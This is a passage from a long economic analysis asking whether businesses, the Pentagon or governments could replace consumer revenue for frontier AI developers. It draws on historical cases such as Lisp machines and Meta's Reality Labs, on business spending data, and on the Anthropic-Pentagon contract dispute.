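AI has lost its customers before. In the 1980s many researchers wrote AI programs in Lisp, a language that ordinary computers ran slowly. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and a few larger firms sold computers with hardware designed for Lisp, usually for tens of thousands of dollars each. The buyers were research laboratories and companies that wanted expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. By 1988 the manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 machines in total.

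The market collapsed in about 1987. General-purpose workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and they cost much less. Many companies also found that expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and gave foolish answers to unusual questions. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics shrank until it closed in 1996. Some of the customers they lost had lost interest in AI, but others had found a cheaper way to do the same work.

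The US military was already paying for AI on a large scale. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because Japan had announced a huge programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA spent $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer design and AI software. It wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles.

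DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time as the companies failed, so military money did not replace commercial money. Jacob Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, thought expert systems were little more than clever programming. He cut AI projects heavily and favoured work on faster computers. Rivalry with Japan had helped start the programme, but it did not prevent these cuts once the people in charge had lost confidence in the research.

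Commercial and military funders lost confidence together, which isn't surprising, since both saw the same disappointing results. In 1984 the researcher Roger Schank had warned that pessimism would spread from scientists to the press and then to funders. The two sources of money were also connected, because laboratories with DARPA grants were among the buyers of Lisp machines. When DARPA cut its grants, the manufacturers lost sales.

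The military never entirely stopped supporting AI. DARPA kept funding speech recognition, and the armed forces used an AI program to plan transport during the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie Mellon University had worked on self-driving vehicles under Strategic Computing, and in 1995 one of its vans steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. Researchers made real progress, but with far less money and ambition than in the early 1980s.

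Consumers later helped AI unintentionally by buying so many personal computers and video games that chipmakers could afford to design much faster processors every few years. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the present boom in AI, on two graphics cards made for gamers. So a technology can benefit from consumer spending on a different product, and a boycott of AI would not have reduced that spending.

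### Meta's Reality Labs

Meta's spending on Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is the best example of a company paying for something its customers would not. The division's losses grew from $4.5 billion in 2019 to $10.2 billion in 2021, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta's AR/VR segment made £2.2bn in 2021 despite record operating loss*. Meta (2026) reported losses of $17.7 billion for 2024 and $19.2 billion for 2025 in its annual results.

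Reality Labs took in about $2.2 billion in both 2021 and 2025, while its losses nearly doubled. By 2025, customers were covering only about a tenth of its costs. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the total loss from late 2020 to the middle of 2026 at about $88 billion. Including the third quarter of 2026, the total is about $92 billion, or roughly $100 billion counting from the beginning of 2019.

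Meta could afford this because of advertising. Facebook, Instagram and its other apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, and Reality Labs used up about 19% of it. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of the shareholders' votes. Other investors could therefore complain but not overrule him. He had justified the spending by saying the metaverse, a shared virtual world where people would work and play, could be worth trillions of dollars by 2030.

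Meta began to cut back in January 2026. It closed three virtual-reality studios, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*, and laid off a tenth of the Reality Labs staff. Fortune (2026) puts the division's workforce at roughly 15,000, so about 1,500 people would have lost their jobs. Meta also largely stopped developing Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, but kept the service running.

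The losses have been slower to fall. In its half-year results, Meta (2026) reported that Reality Labs had lost $8.6 billion, almost as much as in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $833 million. It lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter, when revenue fell 6% to $443 million because people bought fewer headsets. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Meta expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion on the division in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Even after the retreat, the expected loss for 2027 is nearly 50% more than the division lost in 2021.

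Meta has kept improving the technology. The virtual-reality glasses it plans to sell in spring 2027 weigh about 100 grams, but they cost $1,299.99 and need a cable to a separate computer. Sales of its AI glasses are growing, so Meta may yet find the customers its headsets never attracted. But Zuckerberg now says that Meta will release new virtual-reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs", and will develop them more slowly to prioritize AI.

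Poor headset sales have therefore slowed the metaverse and moved slightly more money into AI. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta is shifting money from Reality Labs to its AI work. If the division loses $15 billion in 2027 instead of the $19.2 billion it lost in 2025, Meta will save about $4 billion a year, or around 3% of its expected 2026 capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion.

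### What the new payers wanted

Of these payers, only Meta kept increasing its spending for years while few customers bought. The Pentagon wanted phone calls from remote places, and Iridium's existing satellites could already provide them, so it had no reason to pay for better ones. Meta and DARPA both wanted products that didn't exist yet, but DARPA stopped believing that AI research would soon deliver what it wanted. A payer that replaces consumers seems to fund progress for as long as it needs the next version and expects to get it.

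| | What it cost | Customers | What the substitute payer funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium | about $5 billion by 1998 | about 20,000 subscribers in 1999 | upkeep |
| Concorde | £1.5 billion to £2.1 billion by 1976 | two airlines | full development, then upkeep |
| AI in the 1980s | $1 billion of military money over ten years | buyers of about 7,000 Lisp machines | development at a reduced pace |
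| Reality Labs | about $92 billion in losses since late 2020 | enough to bring in about $2 billion a year | faster development, then cuts |

Frontier AI would need a much richer backer than any of these. Gerut cites a forecast that technology companies will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. Not all of that is for frontier models, but it comes to more than $2 billion a day. At that rate, companies would spend the original cost of Iridium in a little over two days, or perhaps five after adjusting for inflation, and would match Meta's total losses on Reality Labs since late 2020 in about six weeks. The $790 billion is also far more than governments have spent on AI so far.

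Meta's accounts suggest that even a very profitable company would struggle to fill such a gap. Its operations brought in $96.9 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Meta spent about $86 billion of that on capital expenditure, and in the third quarter it spent $2.1 billion more than it brought in. It could lose $19 billion a year on headsets without much trouble, but it has little cash left to increase its AI spending if that spending doesn't start to pay for itself.

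AI companies, however, depend less on any single buyer. Iridium had one large customer after its bankruptcy and Concorde never had more than two, so a single decision could have ended either of them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to so many businesses that, if consumers left, another payer would have to replace only the smaller part of their revenue. The older cases are a better guide to what would happen if businesses stopped paying too.

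AI's equipment is also more flexible than Iridium's. The investors who bought Iridium got a $5 billion network for almost nothing, but they couldn't use old satellites to make better ones. Someone who bought a bankrupt developer's chips could use them to serve the developer's existing models, run experiments and train new models. The buyer could therefore make some progress while paying for little more than electricity, staff and repairs, although it would gradually fall behind any rival still buying new chips.

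## Could demand from businesses fall short as well?

If consumers left but businesses kept paying, OpenAI would keep about half of its revenue and Anthropic most of it. In the autumn of 2026, businesses were still spending more on AI than ever before, but many had begun to look for ways to pay less.

### How many businesses pay for AI

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from a fifth to nearly nine in ten. In the US Census Bureau's representative survey for the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Ramp (2026), which provides corporate cards and bill payments, found that 55.9% of its business customers paid for AI in September, based on a sample of more than 85,000 American firms. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations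 regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the three estimates cover different populations and are based on different questions. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and McKinsey counts an organisation as a user even if only one department uses AI. Ramp misses firms that use only free tools, but counts firms that pay for subscriptions their staff never open. Ramp's measure is still the most useful for estimating developers' revenue, because it records payments.

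The share of firms paying for AI in Ramp's data rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September and reached 56.8% in October, but the rise was not steady. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* found no growth in November 2025, when the share was 45%, and attributed the stall to the fading effect of the latest model improvements. The share then grew by almost 11 points over the next ten months, so a flat month or two is weak evidence that demand has peaked.

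### A few firms pay most of the money

Anthropic's business revenue has grown mainly because the customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much, a net revenue retention of 900%. A few firms can account for most of such a rise. Suppose ten firms each paid a seller $100 a year ago. Since then, two have left, seven have doubled their spending to $200, and one now pays $7,600. The total has risen from $1,000 to $9,000, so the seller's net revenue retention is 900%, even though it lost a fifth of its customers and nearly all the growth came from one firm. Anthropic's revenue is less concentrated than that, since its five largest customers supply only about a quarter of it.

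The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, after growing 13.6-fold. If the 900% covers the same period, customers from a year earlier supplied about two-thirds of that revenue. Those customers will struggle to repeat that growth, since a firm that went from $10,000 a month to $90,000 would now have to reach $810,000. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only $5.4 billion between the second and third.

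Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Kharazian describes these firms as mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. The table gives the median AI spending per employee per month in each group, among firms that pay for AI.

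| | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $8,568 | $9,568 | about $10,200 |
| Top 10% of firms | $740 | $813 | $801 |
| Median firm | $14.74 | $15.70 | $16.32 |

At October's rates, a 100-person company in the top group would spend about $1 million a month on AI, while one at the median would spend $1,632. Developers could therefore lose thousands of ordinary firms as customers with little effect on their revenue.

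The top firms are also alike, so they may well cut back together. Many spend investors' money as well as what their customers pay them. If investors became more cautious about start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose a lot of business revenue even if consumers and ordinary companies wanted AI as much as before.

### The August slowdown

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (September 2026) gave three reasons to doubt that business spending on AI would keep growing quickly. The average price firms paid per million tokens had fallen 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68. The share of tokens going to frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol had dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. And the top 1% of spenders had cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205.

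After a 41% fall in price, customers have to use about 69% more tokens for revenue to stay the same. Use was growing, but Ramp doubted that it was growing fast enough, because most of the increase came from cheaper models.

Developers caused part of the fall in price. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Businesses also moved to cheaper options. In the spring some companies had ranked employees by how many tokens they used, but Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding agent. Other firms began making a cheaper model the default for all staff. Some of the fall may be less meaningful, because developers charge up to 90% less for text that a model has recently processed and stored. A firm that repeatedly sends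 the same documents therefore pays a lower average price without changing models.

The cut by the top 1% is the least certain of these findings. It may be seasonal, since engineers take holidays in August and Ramp has seen similar dips in November and December. The group is also small, and late transactions can change its figures a great deal. Ramp later raised its August figure to $8,568, more than it had first reported for July. The cut may still have happened, since July's figure may have risen too. In early November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still described the heaviest spenders as having peaked in July. The share of tokens going to frontier models had also fallen, but it was still higher than at the start of July.

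### Spending from October to December

Businesses spent more on AI in October than in any earlier month, but Kharazian reports that the total rose only 1.65% from September. Spending per employee in the top 1% rose 9%. Spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If total spending kept rising at 1.65% a month, it would grow about 22% in a year. That would be fast growth for most industries, but AI developers have planned for far more.

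Ramp's weekly data, which cover a smaller group of firms, were more encouraging for developers. In the week ending 23 October, token spending was 8.9% higher than four weeks earlier and token use was 37.1% higher. Over the same four weeks, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, and OpenAI's fell by about as much. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that heavy users usually buy from several suppliers at once, which allows them to shift their spending this quickly.

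Business demand looks weaker in November. The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use there rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison while spending was flat, which implies that the average price fell by about 28%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was also no higher at the end of November than two months earlier.

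OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. At 1.2, price cuts barely raise revenue. Tunguz calculates much higher figures over longer periods, 4.3 for Ramp's firms and 6.8 for OpenRouter, but he compares the growth in use with the fall in price and attributes all of the growth to cheaper tokens. Businesses were also buying coding agents that hadn't existed a year or two before, and would have used more tokens even at constant prices. The true response to price is therefore probably smaller, and part of the drop in OpenRouter's measure may have occurred because fewer new uses appeared in the autumn.

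By early December nobody had published a full month's spending for November or December. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) looked instead at when businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock, about 14% of the week's use would fall on Sunday. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Employees still start and supervise most of the work, so the length of their working day limits how much AI a firm can use. Demand could rise a lot if firms came to trust agents to work alone, but so far the trend has been away from that.

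Ramp's customers were not pulling back on AI spending. Between August and September, the share that paid for AI rose by 1.9 points among construction firms and 1.6 points among retailers, and the median firm spent slightly more in both September and October. Some observers nevertheless see an outright retreat. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reports an economist's warning in October that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back" on AI spending. Kharazian complains instead that spending outside technology and finance grows too slowly to matter, which is still bad for a developer whose plans depend on those firms.

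### What businesses get for their money

How long firms keep paying for AI should depend on what they gain from it. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 companies for *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* (2026). They were large companies in nine sectors, according to *New Survey Says AI Is Falling Woefully Short on One Big Promise* (Small, 2026). The most common target, set by 37% of them, was to cut costs by 11% to 20%. But nearly 40% of the companies that had measured their results had saved 10% or less.

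Many headlines covered only the weaker results, but The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* also reports that about 43% of companies saved more than 10%, and that 14% saved more than 21%. By Bain's own standard, slightly more companies did well than badly.

Saving less than 10% can also be a good return. If a company with costs of $1 billion spends $5 million on AI and saves 5%, it saves $50 million a year, ten times what it spent. It would be foolish to cancel, even though it missed its target. That may be why 90% of the companies were raising their budgets again.

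Their plans to pay for this are less reassuring, because the largest group, 44%, expected to fund new AI from the savings of earlier automation. A firm that counted on saving $15 million but saved only $8 million has $7 million less for the next round than it planned. Unless it finds that money elsewhere in its budget, the shortfall will reduce its spending a year or so later.

Bain blames poor access to data and badly designed processes rather than the technology. It may be right, but it sells advice on those problems.

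In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any increase in their organisation's operating profit. An analyst who finishes a report in two hours instead of four still draws the same salary, so her employer gains only if she spends the saved time on work that customers will pay for, or if it employs fewer analysts. Few employers have reduced their workforce because of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to do so within a year, but only about half that share reported in the 2026 survey that it had.

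Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) is more favourable. The quarter of its customers that spent most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while firms that spent nothing on AI grew by 15%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. But many of the heavy spenders are technology companies, some of which sell AI products themselves, and investors were putting a lot of money into that industry then. Their growth may have led them to spend more on AI, rather than resulted from that spending.

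Some of the spending was probably waste. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeats a consultant's story that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That is more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026, so the amount is somewhat doubtful. Still, Sam Altman called companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Wasteful use is developers' least secure source of revenue because firms can cut it without losing anything.

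### Cheaper models

A business can use more AI every year and still pay frontier developers less if it switches to cheaper models. The simplest switch is to a smaller model from the same developer, such as OpenAI's Terra or Anthropic's Sonnet. The developer keeps the customer but earns less per token.

Programmers on OpenRouter have shifted much further toward cheaper models. Tunguz found in *Model Release Exhaustion* that six models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one week of August. They delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance and cost $0.50 per million tokens on average, against $20 for Claude Fable 5. A customer who moved from Fable to these models would have to use 40 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Even among Anthropic's customers in Ramp's data, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of tokens and 11% of spending a month after its launch.

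An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A firm can run it on its own computers or pay a hosting company. Several hosts can offer the same model, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of computing. Little or none of what the firm spends reaches the frontier developers.

Estimates of how widely businesses use open-weight models depend on which businesses are counted. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses, or 6.4% of those that pay for AI, used services that provide these models. The shares using open-weight models are probably lower, because the services also offer closed ones. But Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that in July 2026 open-weight models handled more than a third of the tokens passing through its gateway, which connects software to many models. Most of Ramp's firms buy ready-made tools for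 their staff, while Vercel's customers are programmers who build AI into their own products and can often change models by editing a line or two of code.

A third of the tokens is also much less than a third of the spending, because open-weight models cost about a seventh of frontier rates, according to Vercel. If every other token had cost the full frontier rate, open-weight models would have accounted for only about 7% of spending. The frontier developers' loss could be much bigger than 7%, because they might otherwise have sold the same tokens at seven times the price. But many customers would have used less at that price, so nobody knows how much revenue the cheaper models displaced.

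Cheap tokens aren't always cheaper in the end. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 completes a typical business task for about $2.56 and calls it the best value on the market, despite its high price per token. The reason is that a weaker model fails more often. If each attempt is independent, then on average

cost of a finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

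Suppose a frontier model costs $2 per attempt at a hard programming task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a cheaper model costs $0.20 and succeeds 20% of the time. If nobody checks the attempts, the cheaper model costs $1 per finished task and the frontier model $2.50. If an employee spends $3 worth of time checking each attempt, the frontier model costs $6.25 per finished task and the cheaper one $16. On an easy task, where both nearly always succeed, the cheaper model costs less even with checking.

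Companies still commonly have people check AI agents' work. In Bain's survey, only 7% of companies run fully autonomous agents, and 38% require a person's approval. This checking protects frontier developers' sales for difficult work, and frontier models' share of business spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%. Their sales for easier work are less secure. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier, so the developer of a new model has only those months to charge extra for tasks that cheaper models can't yet do.

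### When a firm's own customers object

Business demand for AI depends partly on consumer demand, so consumers can still affect it through the companies they buy from. They are most likely to object to AI they can see or hear.

In October 2026 the music streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically from programs that play songs to collect royalties. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so taste alone doesn't explain the low listening.

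People keep making these tracks despite listeners' indifference, because a song costs almost nothing to generate and its maker pays for the tool whether or not anyone listens. If Deezer banned all of these tracks, the companies that sell music generators would lose some customers, but frontier developers would lose very little, since most of their revenue comes from text and code.

Advertisers and game publishers have reacted faster. In December 2025 McDonald's in the Netherlands took down an AI-generated Christmas advertisement within days, after viewers mocked it. The same month, the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a game, *Postal: Bullet Paradise*, just after announcing it, because players had accused its developer of using AI-generated images. Like the fast-food chains that dropped the GM potato, these companies had a cheap alternative, since they could use people or do without.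 But generating an advertisement or a set of game images takes far less computing power than running a coding agent all day.

Firms have been more reluctant to remove AI from customer service, where complaints can force them to employ more people without making them buy less AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people. The next year its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the cuts but kept the bot after the staff union showed that call queues were getting worse.

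Kharazian has begun to sort businesses' AI spending by department. In October, customer support accounted for 13.3% of the spending he could classify, up from 0.8% in June, while engineering accounted for 72%. If every firm in Ramp's data removed AI from customer support, developers would lose about an eighth of this revenue, and spending would take about nine months to recover at October's growth rate. The loss might also do little harm to developers' profits, because Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper models.

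Customers rarely see the other uses, such as writing the code for a bank's app or sorting its invoices. The amount of coding also doesn't depend much on the number of customers. If half the customers leave, a support bot answers half as many questions, but the app still needs about as much programming. The bank would probably cut its programming budget eventually, but only after losing a lot of business.

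Consumers' sensitivity to price has even less effect. When a firm can't easily swap one input for another, its elasticity of demand for an input is roughly the input's share of its costs times the elasticity of demand for the final product, a rule that goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall. In Ramp's September data, AI made up 5.77% of businesses' spending excluding wages. If AI is 5% of a firm's costs and its customers have an elasticity of 2, the elasticity of the firm's demand for AI is only 0.1. A 20% rise in AI prices would then raise the firm's prices by 1% and reduce its sales, and therefore its use of AI, by 2%.

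Customers could refuse hidden uses of AI only if ordinary software had labels like Deezer's and a supplier could honestly promise to avoid AI. That supplier would have to employ more programmers than its rivals, and customers would have to pay more for a product that looked the same. If people spent less on everything, as they do in a recession, business demand for AI would probably fall much more than if they refused only hidden uses of AI.

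## Could governments and armed forces pay for frontier AI?

In a recession, when households and firms cut back together, a government can keep borrowing and spending. It can support frontier AI by buying the use of models or by funding research that nobody would buy yet. It can also invest, lend, or promise to cover other lenders' losses, and it can provide land, power and permits, which make data centres quicker and cheaper to build. Contracts and grants can replace money from private customers, but a loan has to be repaid, and cheap land doesn't help a company that can't afford chips.

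### What governments buy now

In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic signed its contract that July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The full $200 million would be little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The four contracts together are worth up to $800 million, which technology companies now spend on infrastructure in about nine hours.

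Civil agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. The companies presumably hoped that officials would come to depend on the products and pay more later.

Military use of AI has grown quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month for each user, it would spend about $410 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace, so this spending would add less than half a percent to their revenue.

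Heavier use would bring in more revenue. If the Pentagon spent as much on one in a hundred of those users as the top 1% of Ramp's firms spend per employee, about $10,200 a month, it would pay $2.1 billion a year for those 17,000 people alone. That would make it a valuable customer, but it still could not replace the revenue from the public.

Research funding is also small. US civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, much of it at universities. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. It does more to help scientists use AI than to fund the next frontier model.

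### The $46 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for much more. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", $2.4 billion for classified work on AI, and $0.5 billion for projects such as AI-assisted intelligence reports and maintenance. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose roughly $30 billion a year if all their consumers left. The $46 billion is more than that, but MeriTalk describes it as money for a multi-year effort, and most of it would not go to the developers.

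The Pentagon mainly wants to own computers. It now buys clusters of AI chips piecemeal and plans to replace them with large shared data centres, some of which contractors would own and run. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for hardened, secret-rated sites and the chips to fill them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a separate procurement line of $4.2 billion. Both sums are probably parts of the $46 billion. Most of this money would go to chipmakers and builders, and AI developers would gain mainly if the military paid to run their models on the new machines. But the plans include a "strategic training core", so the military might eventually train large models of its own.

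Other totals for military AI can overstate spending on frontier AI because they include vehicles. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports a request of $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Drones need some AI, but buying them does little to fund chatbot developers.

Congress had not provided the $46 billion by late November. All of it is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Senate appropriators were already calling this plan a terrible risk in June (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). President Trump renewed his call for the package on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes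 the full request as a long shot. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He thought a smaller bill might cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

Senate appropriators then moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the ordinary defence bill. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, this includes $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. Munitions probably take most of the rest, so the full $46 billion can't fit, and it is unclear whether the bill contains any of it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a committee led by Trump's own party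 also cut Golden Dome, one of his favourite projects.

### An AI programme the size of Apollo

Governments have paid for enormous technical projects before. The United States spent about $3 billion on the Apollo moon programme in 1966, when its GDP was about $815 billion. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost a little under $1 billion out of a GDP of about $225 billion. Both come to roughly 0.4% of GDP. US GDP is now about $32 trillion, so an equally ambitious AI programme would cost

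0.4% × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

| | A year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| What consumers pay OpenAI and Anthropic | about $30 billion | 0.1% |
| The Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 0.14% |
| All revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, third-quarter pace | $108 billion | 0.34% |
| Apollo or the Manhattan Project at its peak | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's whole budget at its peak in 1966 | about $230 billion | 0.7% |
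| Technology companies' infrastructure spending, 2026 forecast | $790 billion | 2.5% |

A programme this size could replace the revenue from all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers, including businesses, and would nearly cover the two companies' costs. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted operating loss for the third quarter imply costs of about $21 billion. Anthropic's costs were between $17 billion and $18 billion. At that rate, the two companies together spend about $154 billion a year, much of it on serving customers. Without customers to serve, $128 billion would probably cover all the research they do now.

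State funding on the scale of the Apollo programme, or $128 billion, would not pay for the growth that AI companies and their suppliers have planned. The $790 billion in spending is about six times as much, and most of it is for capacity that will open later. Some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing, advertising systems and sites abroad, so a government would need to match a smaller amount, but probably still several times $128 billion. Apollo-scale funding could therefore keep frontier AI advancing, but much more slowly than investors now expect.

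Apollo's cost is a guide to what voters have tolerated, but it isn't a hard limit. The United States spent well over a third of its GDP on the military during the Second World War, and a government that believed it was about to lose a war over AI could spend far more than 0.4% of GDP. A government could also save money by funding one project instead of several competing ones.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

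Military customers also want a say in how the AI they buy is used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. He said the military was already using Claude widely, for example to analyse intelligence. But Anthropic's contract prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also built safeguards against both uses into its models.

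In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the term. Amodei refused on the 26th, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without people.

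The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who should decide which to allow. DW quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the prohibitions would have done little to restrict it. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto, and Anthropic did not want to rely on the law alone.

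OpenAI instead agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It relied on existing law, cited in its contract, and on its own technical safeguards to prevent the same abuses. The deal set off the QuitGPT boycott, but it also gave the Pentagon a replacement almost immediately.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and that Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The order to contractors could have cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract, because they include some of the largest American manufacturers and software companies.

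Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on military work, but it can't make them stop using it for other work.

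On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

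Anthropic's revenue grew during the dispute from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Hegseth designated it, to $17.0 billion in the third. Losing a customer that had agreed to pay up to $200 million had no visible effect on that growth.

The designation may still have hurt Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars of business, presumably because contractors and cautious firms stayed away. Growth this fast could easily hide a loss of $3 billion, which would be about 9% of the $33.2 billion it took in over nine months. Anthropic has an interest in claiming a high figure while it is suing, but its share prospectus also lists government actions as a threat to revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). For now, the US government can affect a developer's income far more by telling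 other customers what to do than by buying or not buying AI itself.

### Loans, guarantees and rescues

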